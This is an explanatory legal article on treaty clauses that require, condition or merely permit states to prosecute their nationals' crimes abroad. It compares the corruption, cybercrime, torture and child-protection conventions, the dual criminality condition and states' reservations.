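# Treaty clauses obliging states to establish jurisdiction over their nationals' conduct abroad

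## What a jurisdiction clause in a treaty does

A jurisdiction clause is the treaty article that sets out when each party must, or may, give its courts power over a crime. Most such clauses appear in suppression conventions, which are treaties whose parties agree to make a defined act criminal at home and to cooperate in prosecuting it. States have concluded suppression conventions on aircraft hijacking (1970), hostage-taking (1979), torture (1984), terrorist bombings (1997), corruption (2003) and many other subjects. The clauses usually start with crimes committed on a party's own territory. Many also cover crimes that a party's nationals commit in other countries, so that someone who pays a bribe abroad, for example, can be tried for it at home.

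To see what a clause of this kind adds, one has to know what states may already do without it.

### Making law, trying cases and sending police

Lawyers use "jurisdiction" to mean a state's legal authority over people, property and conduct, and usually divide it into three kinds. The United Nations Secretariat set out this division in a 2006 paper for the International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that studies and drafts rules of international law. Prescriptive jurisdiction is the authority to make laws about conduct, such as a ban on bribing foreign officials. Adjudicative jurisdiction is the authority to decide cases under those laws. Enforcement jurisdiction is the authority to make people comply, which in criminal matters means searches, arrests and prison.

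The three kinds of jurisdiction depend on each other. A state cannot validly try or punish anyone under a law it had no authority to make. But the limits on each kind differ, because a law about events in another country intrudes on that country less than a trial does, and much less than foreign detectives working on its territory.

The classic judgment on these limits is *The Case of the S.S. Lotus* (1927), decided by the Permanent Court of International Justice, a forerunner of today's International Court of Justice. On 2 August 1926 the French steamer Lotus collided on the high seas with the Turkish steamer Boz-Kourt, and eight Turkish sailors and passengers died. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons. France argued that Turkey needed a rule of international law authorising the prosecution. Turkey replied that it could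 prosecute unless a rule forbade it. The court ruled for Turkey. It held that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless custom or a treaty permits it, but that within its own territory a state has "a wide measure of discretion" to apply its laws and its courts to things that happened abroad.

Serdy (2026) writes that the judgment allowing that discretion now meets near-universal disapproval. According to Ryngaert's *The concept of jurisdiction in international law* (2015), states appear to have moved since the 1930s to a stricter view, under which a state needs a recognised basis for making law about conduct abroad.

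This disagreement makes little difference for a state's own nationals. The judges in 1927 noted that even the theory of strictly territorial criminal law, which France favoured, left an exception for a state's power over its nationals abroad. Judge Loder, who dissented, also accepted that a state's criminal law may extend to crimes its nationals commit abroad, because they remain subject to the law of their own country.

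The ban on exercising power in another state's territory has held up much better. Each state has the exclusive right to carry out state functions on its own territory. A foreign officer who makes an arrest there without consent violates that right, even if the suspect is the officer's compatriot and the law behind the arrest is valid. The United Nations paper cites the best-known breach, Israel's kidnapping of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann in Argentina in 1960. A state may exercise such power abroad with consent. For example, a Scottish court could try the Lockerbie bombing case in the Netherlands because the governments had agreed to it. Ryngaert notes that lawyers have not fully settled whether the ban covers remote searches of computers in another country.

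A state can pass a statute that covers its nationals everywhere, because the statute alone does not interfere with the police and courts of other countries. To enforce it, the state has to wait until the person returns, seize property within its own territory, or ask the other country for help.

### The bases of jurisdiction

In a hypothetical case, a sales manager who is a national of state A flies to state B, hands an official there cash to win a road-building contract, and then flies home.

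State B has territorial jurisdiction, the power over acts that take place wholly or partly on its territory. This is the least contested basis for jurisdiction. It is enough for one element of the crime to take place on a state's territory, so if the manager first offered the money by telephone from an office in A, both states can treat the bribe as an offence committed on their own territory.

State A has nationality jurisdiction (also called active personality), which is a state's power over acts that its nationals commit anywhere. The United Nations paper counts companies, ships and aircraft as nationals for this purpose.

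States can also claim jurisdiction over conduct abroad on other bases. Passive personality jurisdiction is a state's power over acts abroad against its nationals. States used to dispute it, and the United States once protested strongly when Mexico prosecuted an American for an offence against a Mexican on American soil. It has since gained acceptance, especially for terrorism. Under the protective principle, a state may punish foreigners for acts abroad that threaten its fundamental interests, such as its security or currency. The effects doctrine covers foreigners' conduct abroad that has substantial effects inside the state, and governments have used it mostly against price-fixing and other restraints on competition.

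Universal jurisdiction requires no link between the state and the crime. It is based on the gravity of the offence, although Ryngaert observes that in practice states often use it only when the suspect is within their borders. Many suppression conventions contain this limited version, known as presence-based jurisdiction, which gives a state power over a suspect found on its territory, whatever the suspect's nationality and wherever the act took place.

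### Permission and obligation

General international law permits state A to punish its sales manager but does not require it to. A state can leave its nationality jurisdiction unused, and many have largely done so. According to the United Nations paper, common-law countries tend to prosecute their nationals' crimes abroad only when these are very serious, such as treason, murder and bigamy. Yet these countries have never protested when other states claimed much wider jurisdiction over their own nationals. Under customary law alone, a manager from one country may therefore risk prison at home for a bribe abroad while a competitor from another country does not, and neither government has broken any rule.

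A treaty clause can turn a state's permission to establish jurisdiction into a duty. Each party promises the others that its courts will have power over the offence in stated circumstances. A party that fails to pass the necessary law breaches the treaty, and the other parties can hold it responsible. Ryngaert connects such duties with a wider change in international law, from rules that mainly keep states from interfering with each other to rules that require them to cooperate for shared ends.

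Not all treaties require states to establish jurisdiction over their nationals' conduct abroad, even when the crimes are equally grave. The International Law Commission, in *The obligation to extradite or prosecute (aut dedere aut judicare)* (2014), recalls the International Court of Justice's 2007 statement that the Genocide Convention of 1948 obliges its parties to establish only territorial jurisdiction. The convention does not stop a party from trying its nationals for genocide committed abroad, but it does not require the party to establish jurisdiction to do so. The effect of a jurisdiction clause therefore depends largely on whether it uses "shall" or "may" before the words about nationals.

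Even a clause saying that a state "shall" establish jurisdiction only requires the state to have that jurisdiction. Other articles of the same treaty determine whether the state must exercise it against a particular suspect.

In the Lotus case, the Permanent Court of International Justice remarked that states had for years been drafting conventions on jurisdiction to fill gaps in it and to remove conflicts between states' claims. These aims are somewhat at odds, because the surest way to close a gap is to give more states power over the same act, and each added state is another possible party to a conflict.

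### The four parts of a suppression convention

A jurisdiction clause requires the parties to a treaty to establish jurisdiction over an offence, but it does little by itself. In a suppression convention, it works together with provisions that define the offence, oblige the parties to extradite or prosecute suspects, and commit them to cooperate. The International Law Commission found roughly this set of provisions in most such conventions drafted since 1970, along with duties to take the suspect into custody and open a preliminary inquiry.

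The bribe in state B illustrates all four. Suppose A and B are both parties to the United Nations Convention against Corruption of 2003. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime advises governments on how to carry out the convention, and its *Legislative guide for the implementation of the United Nations Convention against Corruption* (2012) covers the duties article by article.

The treaty first requires each party to make it a crime to bribe its own officials, and also a crime to bribe foreign officials to win international business. State B probably already had a law against bribing its own officials, but State A may not have had one against bribing foreign officials, since an ordinary bribery statute covers only bribery of that country's own officials. Once both states have passed these laws, what the manager did is a crime in both.

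The convention requires State B to establish jurisdiction over the offence because the manager committed it on B's territory. State A, like any other party, may establish jurisdiction over offences its nationals commit abroad, but it must do so only if it refuses to extradite someone solely because that person is its national.

That condition applies when B asks A to extradite the manager. Extradition under the convention normally requires dual criminality, meaning that the act must be a crime in both countries, and the shared definition meets this requirement. If A extradites the manager, the trial takes place in B. But many states' laws forbid them to extradite their own nationals. If A refuses solely because the manager is its national, it must, at B's request, submit the case to its own prosecutors without undue delay. This is the duty to extradite or prosecute (*aut dedere aut judicare*).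 The prosecutors weigh the evidence as they would for any other grave offence, and they may decide that it is too weak to justify a trial.

A may well have little evidence, because most of it is in B: the official, the tender documents and the account that received the cash. Police from A cannot simply collect it there, for the reasons given in the Lotus judgment. The convention obliges B to help with evidence, and B may not refuse on grounds of bank secrecy. If both states are investigating, their authorities must consult each other, as appropriate, to coordinate their actions. According to UNODC, one state may defer to the other, they may share information, or they may divide the suspects, with A perhaps pursuing the manager and B the official.

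The case can fail if any one part is missing. Without the shared offence, A may have no crime to charge and no ground for extradition. Without jurisdiction over acts abroad, a state that refuses to surrender its nationals becomes a refuge for them. Without cooperation, A's prosecutors have a suspect but no witnesses. The International Court of Justice made a similar point in 2012, when it called the duties in the convention against torture "elements of a single conventional mechanism".

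### Whose law the court applies

All these duties fall on states. The sales manager is not a party to the Convention against Corruption and so cannot breach it. When a court in A tries the case, the indictment and the sentence are both based on A's own criminal code or bribery act.

As Neil Boister, a scholar of transnational criminal law, describes the arrangement, the parties agree by treaty to criminalise certain activities and to cooperate, and each then enforces its own criminal law. *Monitoring compliance in international criminal law* draws the same distinction between treaties that oblige states to criminalise conduct in domestic law and rules that make individuals responsible under international law itself. Rules that bind individuals directly were the basis of the Nuremberg trials and are the basis of the International Criminal Court's work, but no such court tries people for bribing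 a road official.

The national statute therefore matters. UNODC warns legislators against copying the convention's wording directly into their codes, because national law generally has to be clearer and more specific than a treaty. If A never passes a statute, the manager can normally answer that A's law contained no such crime. B's complaint is then against A, for breaking its promise. Passing a statute late can also cause a state to fall short of its other duties. In the same 2012 case, between Belgium and Senegal, the International Court of Justice found that Senegal's delay in legislating had hindered it from inquiring into the facts and submitting the case to its prosecutors, as it was obliged to do.

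### Why the question arises for AI

A company that develops AI may be organised under the law of one state, employ researchers who are nationals of several others, and rent computers in yet another for a training run, the computation that sets an AI model's parameters. In 2006 the United Nations Secretariat listed multinational companies and cross-border use of the internet among the reasons states increasingly legislate for conduct abroad. If the country with the computers has no law against a particular training run, the home states of the company and its staff may pass one that applies to them there, but need not do so unless a treaty obliges them to.

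## Clauses on crimes by nationals abroad: required, conditional and optional

Most suppression conventions since the 1970s provide that each party "shall take such measures as may be necessary to establish its jurisdiction" over the treaty's offences in a list of cases. Many add a second list, opening with "may", of cases in which a party is free to do the same. Some treaties put crimes by nationals abroad in the first list and some in the second. The OECD convention on bribing foreign officials puts them in neither, and instead makes the duty depend on how a state already treats its nationals' other crimes abroad.

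| Force | Treaty | Year | Article | Wording on nationals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required | Convention against Torture | 1984 | 5(1)(b) | "shall", "when the alleged offender is a national of that State" |
| Required | Terrorist Bombings Convention | 1997 | 6(1)(c) | "shall", when the offence "is committed by a national of that State" |
| Required | Terrorism Financing Convention | 1999 | 7(1)(c) | "shall", in the same words |
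| Required | Budapest Convention on Cybercrime | 2001 | 22(1)(d) | "shall", for an offence "by one of its nationals", if the act is also a crime where it took place or no state has territorial jurisdiction there |
| Conditional | OECD Anti-Bribery Convention | 1997 | 4(2) | a party "which has jurisdiction to prosecute its nationals for offences committed abroad shall" extend it to foreign bribery |
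| Optional | Organized Crime Convention | 2000 | 15(2)(b) | "may also", for an offence by a national or a stateless resident |
| Optional | UN Convention against Corruption | 2003 | 42(2)(b) | "may also", for the same persons |
| Optional | UN Convention against Cybercrime | 2024 | 22(2)(b) | "may also", for the same persons |

### The required clauses

The Convention against Torture has the plainest clause. It requires each party to have a law that lets its courts try its nationals for torture committed in another country. This applies even if the victim is a foreigner, the other country has not joined the treaty, or nobody has asked for extradition. The clauses in the two terrorism conventions are just as brief.

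A 1973 convention on attacks against diplomats already used the wording that later appeared in the torture convention. The 1970 hijacking convention required states connected with the aircraft to establish jurisdiction, such as the state of registration and the state where it landed with the hijacker on board, but not the hijacker's state of nationality. States did not add that requirement until a 2010 protocol.

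The Budapest Convention is a treaty on computer crime from the Council of Europe, a human-rights and legal organisation separate from the European Union. Its clause on nationals also uses "shall", but imposes a weaker duty. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001) bases the clause on the principle that nationals must obey their own country's law even when abroad. A party must be able to prosecute a national for hacking abroad if hacking is also a crime where it took place (the dual criminality condition), or if the national acted outside any state's territory, for instance on the high seas. A party may opt out of this clause through a reservation, but not out of the duty to cover crimes on its own territory.

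Territorial jurisdiction already covers many offences under that treaty. By the Council of Europe's account, a party has territorial jurisdiction when the attacked computer is on its soil, even if the attacker is elsewhere. The nationality clause therefore matters mostly when a national who is abroad attacks a computer that is also abroad. The drafters also relied on this clause when they decided against making each party cover offences involving satellites registered in its name. They reasoned that unlawful signals start or end on earth, and that the nationality clause would cover a national who acted outside any state's territory.

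### A duty that depends on existing law

Article 4(2) of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention applies only to parties that can already prosecute their nationals for offences abroad. These parties must extend that power to the bribery of foreign officials, "according to the same principles".

If state A's criminal code covers every serious offence by its nationals, wherever they commit it, A must also cover the bribe that the sales manager from A pays to a road official in state B. A rival manager from state C might pay the same official, but C prosecutes its nationals for acts abroad only in cases of murder and treason. Under the OECD's official commentaries, where a country applies nationality jurisdiction only to certain types of offence, its "principles" include those on which it selected them. C can therefore argue that it chose murder and treason for their gravity and that bribery is not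 grave enough to include. If that argument succeeds, the two managers would still face unequal risks at home, as they do under custom alone.

Two other paragraphs of Article 4 reduce the unevenness. Each party must cover bribery that takes place even partly on its territory. Under the commentaries, this requirement should be read broadly, so a telephone call or an email from C may be enough. Each party must also review whether its basis for jurisdiction is effective against foreign bribery, and take remedial steps if it is not. C therefore cannot use its legal tradition as a reason to do nothing, although the convention does not prescribe a particular remedy.

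### Article 42 of the Convention against Corruption

Article 42 of the Convention against Corruption, on jurisdiction, is almost the same as the corresponding article of the Organized Crime Convention and was later reused in the UN cybercrime treaty. This section goes through it one paragraph at a time.

Paragraph 1 requires each party to establish jurisdiction over the convention's offences when they are committed on its territory, on a ship flying its flag, or on an aircraft registered under its laws at the time of the offence. An interpretative note from the negotiations records the understanding that an offence may take place in the territory "in whole or in part". A state whose bribery law already applied throughout its territory may only need to check that the law also covers these ships and aircraft.

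Paragraph 2 is the optional list. "Subject to article 4", which protects other states' sovereignty, a party "may also" establish jurisdiction in four cases:

- the victim is one of its nationals;
- the offender is one of its nationals, or a stateless person who habitually lives in its territory;
- someone abroad attempts, assists or conspires in money-laundering that is to take place in its territory;
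- the offence is against the state itself.

A foreign citizen who lives permanently in the country is not on this list. If a citizen of C who resides in A pays the bribe in B, paragraph 2 does not expressly permit A to try that person as an offender.

Paragraphs 3 and 4 cover suspects whom a state does not extradite, and under paragraph 5, states pursuing the same conduct are to consult each other.

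Paragraph 6, a saving clause, provides that the convention does not exclude any criminal jurisdiction that a party has established under its domestic law, "without prejudice to norms of general international law". The article's lists are therefore not exhaustive, and A can still cover its foreign residents if general international law allows it. UNODC explains that the aim was to leave the general rules on jurisdiction unchanged while encouraging states to widen their own jurisdiction, so that serious crimes do not go uncovered.

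When read with paragraph 6, the optional clause on nationals adds very little to states' powers, because customary international law already let them punish their nationals for acts abroad. The clause works mainly as a recommendation, and UNODC's guide describes states as "invited to consider" it. The optional clause on victims adds more, because some states used to deny that customary law allowed jurisdiction based on the victim's nationality.

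At a minimum, a state must have a law covering bribery on its territory, ships and aircraft. Only a state that refuses to extradite its nationals because they are nationals also needs a law that lets its courts try them in those cases.

That leaves a gap in the case of the sales manager. Suppose the manager is back in A after making every part of the deal in B, and the official who took the cash is close to B's government. B never asks for extradition, so A has refused nothing and paragraph 3 does not apply. If A did only the minimum Article 42 requires, it has complied in full, but its prosecutors have no offence to charge. A clause like the torture convention's would have required A to have the power to prosecute from the start.

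### Why negotiators wrote "shall" or "may"

The two verbs reflect two ways of dealing with a national who commits a crime in another country and comes home. According to the Council of Europe, states with a civil-law tradition, whose law rests on comprehensive codes, apply nationality jurisdiction most often. Many of them refuse to extradite their nationals, so they can only offer to try them at home. Common-law states such as the United Kingdom and the United States have traditionally based jurisdiction on the place where the crime happened, where the witnesses are and a local jury can hear them. They are generally willing to extradite their nationals to face trial there.

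Either practice can bring an offender to trial. A treaty meant to attract both groups only has to ensure that no state refuses to extradite an offender and then also fails to prosecute. The narrow duty in Article 42(3) does this, and the Budapest Convention contains the same duty and allows no reservation to it. With that duty in place, territorial states had little reason to accept a general duty to establish jurisdiction over nationals abroad. The other states lost little by leaving such jurisdiction optional, since their own codes already provided for it.

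The drafting papers fit this explanation, though they do not prove it. The 1988 UN drug-trafficking convention had already made jurisdiction over nationals optional, using the word "may". The United Nations' *Draft report* (2000), from the ninth session of negotiations on the Organized Crime Convention, gives the text of the jurisdiction article, with footnotes on the points still in dispute. The United Kingdom and the United States wanted a different text for the paragraph on required jurisdiction, but most delegations preferred the existing one. Japan wanted states to have to establish jurisdiction also when they refused extradition because the requesting country might impose a punishment unknown in their own law. Denmark proposed the word "solely" in the phrase about refusing extradition on the ground of nationality. None of the footnotes records an objection to the "may" before nationals,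 so it seems that delegations were no longer disputing it by June 2000, and they may never have done so.

Two years later the corruption negotiators started from nearly the same text. The United Nations' *Proposals and contributions received from Governments* (2002) contains a version of the article from Austria, Colombia, Mexico and the Netherlands. It left nationality under "may", although all four countries have civil-law systems and might have been expected to push for "shall". Mexico and Colombia did try to move jurisdiction over offences against the state itself, such as the theft of public money, into the required list, but it became the last item in the optional list. The "may" before nationals in the corruption treaty therefore looks more like inherited wording that none of the four thought worth reopening than a concession won by common-law states during the negotiations.

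The nature of the offences probably explains much of why the torture and terrorism treaties use "shall". Common-law states already made exceptions to territoriality for very serious crimes, and torture and bombings are serious and fairly narrow categories. Corruption and organised crime treaties cover a much wider range of conduct, some of it fairly ordinary, such as paying a small bribe or helping to move its proceeds. The state where torture happens may also be protecting the torturer, in which case a rule that applies only if that state requests extradition would be useless.

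The gravity of an offence does not fully explain whether a treaty requires jurisdiction over nationals. Genocide is at least as grave as the financing of terrorism, yet the Genocide Convention goes no further than territorial jurisdiction. States wrote it before clauses on nationals had become routine. The Budapest Convention is an exception in the other direction, since it requires jurisdiction over nationals for offences that can be quite minor. The dual criminality condition and the right to opt out made that requirement acceptable.

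The newest draft, on crimes against humanity, follows the torture convention. The International Law Commission completed it in 2019. It covers acts such as murder, enslavement or torture committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. Draft article 7 provides that each state "shall" establish jurisdiction when the alleged offender is its national, wherever the crime was committed. When the alleged offender is a stateless resident or the victim is a national, the state establishes jurisdiction only "if that State considers it appropriate". The article has no dual criminality condition. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly decided to convene a conference, with sessions in 2028 and 2029, to turn the draft into a treaty. States can still change the text before they adopt it.

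### The UN cybercrime treaty and its clause on victims

The UN Convention against Cybercrime returned to the model of the UN Convention against Corruption. Article 22 requires each party to establish jurisdiction over offences committed on its territory, ships and aircraft. Jurisdiction is optional when the offender or victim is a national, or when the offence is committed against the state. Egypt had proposed making nationality jurisdiction mandatory, but the final text uses "may". A state that is also party to the Budapest Convention, and has not opted out of its nationality clause, still has the stricter duty for the offences in that treaty.

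The General Assembly adopted the convention on 24 December 2024. It opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025 and, according to UNODC, stays open until 31 December 2026. It will enter into force only after 40 states have become parties. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that, as of 4 December 2026, 96 countries had signed and three had ratified. The United States had not signed. The Dutch government's treaty database lists the three as Qatar, which ratified in February 2026, and Azerbaijan and Viet Nam, which ratified in April (Verdragenbank, *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit*). Russia, which first proposed the treaty, was due to submit it to its parliament by the end of 2026 and to ratify it with reservations, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism,’ ‘subversion’*.

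In *Jurisdictional Creep*, Scher-Zagier (2025) criticises Article 22 for greatly expanding passive personality jurisdiction, which is based on the victim's nationality, while negotiators argued over which acts to make criminal. Earlier treaties had mostly allowed it for terrorism and violence, but this one allows it for offences such as illegal access to a computer, which each state can define broadly. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, an American journalist working in the United States finds a badly configured American database that exposes Russians' personal data, and reports on it. Russia charges the journalist with illegal access and asks Turkey to make the arrest when the journalist passes through Istanbul on holiday.

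Scher-Zagier also expects the treaty to affect the law beyond dealings between its parties. A state that ratifies it accepts that jurisdiction based on the victim's nationality is lawful for a broad class of ordinary crimes. If most states ratify the treaty, this basis for jurisdiction may become part of customary law, and countries that have long objected to it, such as the United States, would find it harder to keep objecting.

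The claim about the lack of debate has decent support. The negotiators first agreed on a treaty with a preamble and eight chapters, then later added a chapter on jurisdiction, which they discussed in closed informal sessions. The United Nations' *Explanatory notes on the Draft text of the convention* (2023), prepared by the committee's chair, trace Article 22 to a proposal from an informal group and to Article 42 of the Convention against Corruption. The notes single out only the paragraph on offences against the state for further discussion. They give the example of someone tampering with a government's data on servers in another country, but do not mention individual victims.

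But closed sessions leave no public record, so a thin record is weak evidence that nobody cared. Scher-Zagier's own comparison of the drafts also counts slightly against the claim. The January 2023 draft would have let a state establish jurisdiction when the victim was one of its companies, and the final text does not, so somebody must have read that line closely enough to narrow it.

On the expansion, Scher-Zagier acknowledges that the wording is copied from earlier treaties. The Organized Crime Convention and the Convention against Corruption both let a party claim jurisdiction over offences against its nationals, and the latter has 191 parties. Scher-Zagier argues that those treaties are narrower in practice, since one deals with organised groups and the other mainly with public officials, whereas anyone with a laptop can commit a cybercrime. This is a fair point about the range of people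 affected, but it is not a complete answer, because both older treaties also cover money-laundering, which private individuals commit too.

The word "expansion" also overstates the legal effect, because Article 22 obliges no state to claim jurisdiction over crimes against its nationals. The Budapest Convention does not mention this basis of jurisdiction, but it never prohibited it and has its own saving clause. France has claimed jurisdiction over nearly any serious crime against a French national since 1975, without needing a treaty. The new treaty adds pressure on other states to help. Parties must give each other "the widest measure" of legal assistance, and Scher-Zagier finds nothing that lets a party refuse just because it dislikes the basis of jurisdiction. A party may still refuse assistance if the act is not a crime under its own law, and it has no duty to extradite for political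 offences. In the hypothetical case, Turkey could therefore refuse Russia's request, but the concern is that it could also agree to it.

It is too early to judge the prediction about custom. Scher-Zagier thought in 2025 that most states would probably ratify, and three have. Their reservations, as listed in the Verdragenbank, concern matters such as disputes before the International Court of Justice, not Article 22. That is consistent with Scher-Zagier's view that states are indifferent to the clause, but three ratifications are a small sample. On the present evidence, the treaty extends an existing permission to many more kinds of conduct but has not yet changed the general law.

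### Arguments for and against nationality jurisdiction

The main argument for covering nationals abroad is that it leaves them no safe place to commit the crime. UNODC describes people who commit serious corruption as powerful, sophisticated and mobile. Such people can choose a country with weak laws or friendly officials. Their home state still has power over them wherever they go, because they usually want to return, or at least to keep their property there and a valid passport.

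One reply is that the home state has less control over its nationals abroad than it seems to, since it can do little while the suspect stays away. Another is that the host state may have deliberately left the act legal, in which case the home state is overriding the host state's decision about its own territory. Treaties can respect that decision by requiring dual criminality, but this restores the safe haven, at least for people who choose a country where the act is legal.

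A second argument for the broader duty is that where a state bars the extradition of its nationals, a trial at home is the only option. One reply is that this justifies only the narrower duty, which begins when a state refuses extradition. States could also drop the bar, since common-law states function without one.

The Council of Europe explains that under the Budapest Convention's version of the narrower duty, a state need not submit a case to its prosecutors if no one has requested extradition, or if it refused extradition for a reason other than nationality. The host state must also ask for the local prosecution. In the case of the road official with friends in government, the host state would make neither request. Cases like this establish the need for a general clause, which extradition bars alone do not.

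Scher-Zagier objects to jurisdiction based on the victim's nationality because people cannot be expected to know the criminal law of every country whose citizens they might harm. The US State Department made the same objection in the 1880s, when it spoke of an "indefinite responsibility". Jurisdiction based on the offender's nationality is fairer because it adds only one foreseeable legal system, that of a country where the person normally has political rights. This argument is weaker for someone who emigrated as a child, or who has two nationalities and has never lived in one of the countries.

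The practical objection to prosecuting nationals for crimes abroad is that most of the evidence is in the host state, out of reach of the home state's police. The problem is greatest in common-law courts, which rely heavily on witnesses who appear in person. Defendants may also be unable to compel foreign witnesses to come and testify for them.

Supporters can reply that prosecutors remain free to drop a weak case, and that the host state has a treaty duty to help with evidence. These points justify having the law, but they do not show that anyone will use it. If the host state is shielding the offender, its help with evidence is likely to be poor too.

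Another concern is that a national abroad is subject to two criminal laws at once, so both states may investigate, demand documents and eventually try the person. Treaties direct the states to consult each other, and rules against double prosecution may prevent a second trial. But the duty to consult is weak. The Council of Europe notes that under the Budapest Convention a party may delay or decline consultation if it thinks consulting would harm its investigation. A clause that covers every party's nationals also makes such overlaps more common, even if rules exist to resolve them.

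The most serious objection, for treaties with broadly drawn offences, is that governments can use the clause against exiles. People who flee a country usually keep its nationality for at least some years, so its criminal law still applies to them. During the cybercrime negotiations, China proposed "special consideration" for requests for legal assistance where the conduct was not a crime in the state receiving the request and affected only the requesting state's nationals. Scher-Zagier reads this as a sign that China would use the treaty to pursue its own nationals abroad, and presents it as a danger of passive personality jurisdiction. It is at least as much a danger of nationality jurisdiction, because if both the exile and the supposed victim are Chinese, China can rely on the exile's nationality. Deleting the provision on victims' nationality would therefore protect the exile very little.

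Computer crime charges can easily be used against political speech. In 2021 Pakistan arrested two journalists, seemingly over political commentary, on allegations that included electronic forgery and transmitting malicious code. Those arrests took place inside Pakistan, but a state could include the same charges in a request to another country.

States had this power before the treaties existed. A government can pass a law covering its exiles' conduct and try them in their absence without any convention. It needs other states to make the arrest and supply the evidence, and they may refuse when the act is not a crime under their own law or when the offence is political. Because they are allowed but not required to refuse, an exile has little protection in a country on good terms with the home government. The definition of the offence therefore matters more than whether the clause requires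 or only permits jurisdiction. A duty to cover nationals who commit torture gives a government almost nothing to use against its critics, while even an optional clause can help it a good deal if the treaty's offences are vague enough to include what the critics publish.

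## Limits on the clauses: dual criminality, reservations and companies

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime provides that parties "shall" establish jurisdiction over computer crimes their nationals commit abroad, but a party can comply fully and still lack jurisdiction over many of these crimes. The duty does not apply if the state where the act took place does not punish it. Some parties have also opted out by reservation, and it is unclear how far the duty covers new citizens and companies.

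### Acts that the host state does not punish

The dual criminality condition in the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025) requires the offence to be "punishable under criminal law where it was committed", unless it was committed where no state has territorial jurisdiction.

Suppose a national of state A, which has made no reservation, writes and sells a program for breaking into banks' computers while living in state D. Article 6 of the convention obliges A to make it a crime to produce or sell such a program with the intent that someone use it to commit a computer crime. If this is also a crime in D, A must have a law that lets its courts try the programmer. If it is not a crime in D, A has no duty to give its courts jurisdiction over what the programmer did there. If the programmer did the same work in an unclaimed part of Antarctica, A would have that duty, because no state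 has territorial jurisdiction there.

This odd result arises because the condition is meant to respect the host state's decision about its own territory. In unclaimed territory no state has made such a decision, and without A's law no court might be able to hear the case. But the clause treats a state that deliberately allows an act the same as one that merely neglected to ban it.

The gap closes only in part as more states join, because every party must make the treaty's offences criminal but the convention lets parties leave some acts out. Norway, Switzerland, Chile and Sri Lanka have each reserved the right not to criminalise the trade in programs designed for hacking, as opposed to the trade in stolen passwords. Germany has reserved the right not to punish attempts to intercept data. So even if D were a party in good standing, A's duty would still depend on which reservations D had made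 and how D had used them.

On a literal reading, the words "under criminal law" also exclude acts that carry only non-criminal penalties where they are committed. Azerbaijan has declared that it treats the less dangerous acts under Article 6 as punishable breaches of law but not as criminal offences, unless they cause serious harm. A foreigner who commits such an act there may be fined, but on this reading the foreigner's home state need not be able to prosecute.

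The clause is less clear when the crime crosses a border. If the programmer sits in D and breaks into a hospital's computer in state E, E also has territorial jurisdiction because the attacked computer is there. Arguably, the programmer then committed the offence in both states and E's law alone meets the condition, but the text does not settle whether one state's law is enough. If so, a permissive host mainly protects conduct that begins and ends on its own soil, such as making tools or attacking local computers.

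Article 22 also does not explain how closely the two states' crimes must match. For requests for evidence, Article 25 of the convention treats dual criminality as met when the conduct is a crime in both states, even if they name or classify it differently. The same approach would make sense for jurisdiction, since hacking is still punishable in D even if D prosecutes it as a kind of trespass.

The convention's separate duty concerning nationals whom a party refuses to extradite cannot fill the gap left by D's law, because it covers only offences that both states punish with a maximum sentence of at least a year in prison.

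### Treaties that drop the condition

The Council of Europe's 2005 convention on human trafficking repeated the Budapest condition almost word for word. The 2007 Lanzarote Convention, on the sexual exploitation and abuse of children, took a different approach. Article 25, set out in full in the Council of Europe's *Factsheet* on the treaty's jurisdiction rules, requires each party to establish jurisdiction over offences its nationals commit anywhere. For the gravest offences, paragraph 4 forbids a party to make that jurisdiction depend on whether the act is a crime in the host state. These offences include sexual abuse, offences concerning child prostitution, the production of abuse images, and making children take part in pornographic performances.

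The negotiators were targeting sex tourism. The Council of Europe's commentary on the treaty describes people travelling abroad to do things to children that were crimes at home, in some cases to states that lacked the will, the resources or the laws to deal with them. This weakens the usual case for dual criminality. A state that lacks the resources to investigate, or has no suitable statute, has not made a considered decision that other states would be overriding, so the condition would protect only the visitor.

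Paragraph 4 does not cover every offence in the treaty, so a party may still apply dual criminality to nationals who possess or distribute abuse images abroad, or who groom a child online. The committee that monitors the treaty objected to this in March 2022, after studying cases that involve sexual images children have made of themselves. These cases often cross borders, and investigators sometimes cannot find out which country the child is in. Dual criminality is hard to apply if nobody knows which country's law to check.

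If the home state's law requires a complaint before a case can start, the host state can also block a prosecution by not making one. For the gravest offences, paragraph 6 of Article 25 bars parties from making prosecution conditional on a report from the victim or from the state where the abuse took place. According to the Council of Europe, the committee found that 24 of the 43 parties it examined still had such a requirement for at least some of these cases, although Moldova later showed that its law did not.

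The negotiators allowed an exception for nationals who have emigrated. For two forms of sexual abuse, those that exploit a position of trust or a child's particular vulnerability, a party may choose, by reservation, to disregard the host state's law only when the offender habitually lives in the party's own territory. The Council of Europe explains that sex tourists do not typically commit these offences. It adds that the exception should not benefit people on temporary postings abroad, such as soldiers and aid workers.

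The Council of Europe's 2011 convention on violence against women also drops dual criminality for several offences, including sexual violence, forced marriage and female genital mutilation, but it allows reservations on this point. In both treaties, states gave up the condition for acts they were unwilling to treat as a matter of local choice. Getting the same agreement on the sale of hacking tools would be harder, because several parties to the Budapest Convention have declined to make it a crime even at home.

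### Reservations to the Budapest Convention

A reservation is a statement a state makes when joining a treaty to exclude or change part of its obligations. Article 22(2) of the Budapest Convention allows a party to reserve the right not to apply the rules on ships, aircraft and nationals, or to apply them "only in specific cases or conditions".

Twelve of the 84 parties to the Convention on Cybercrime have reservations in place under Article 22(2), and all twelve restrict the clause on nationals. Latvia had one too but withdrew it in 2011. The Dutch government publishes the parties' reservations in Overheid.nl's *Convention on Cybercrime*, which listed 82 parties in July 2026. Overheid.nl has since recorded the accessions of Seychelles in September and Kazakhstan in October.

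| Party | Limit on the duty to cover nationals abroad |
|---|---|
| Argentina, Canada, Chile, United Kingdom | Does not accept the duty |
| United States | Accepts it only as far as federal law provides |
| New Zealand | Accepts it only where its law already covers acts abroad |
| Türkiye | Accepts it only within two articles of its own criminal code |
| Australia | Excludes forgery, fraud, child abuse images and copyright offences |
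| Japan | Excludes one offence of helping unauthorised access without knowing the recipient's purpose |
| Belgium | Requires that the host state punish the act and that the suspect be in Belgium; if the victim is foreign, also requires a complaint or official notice |
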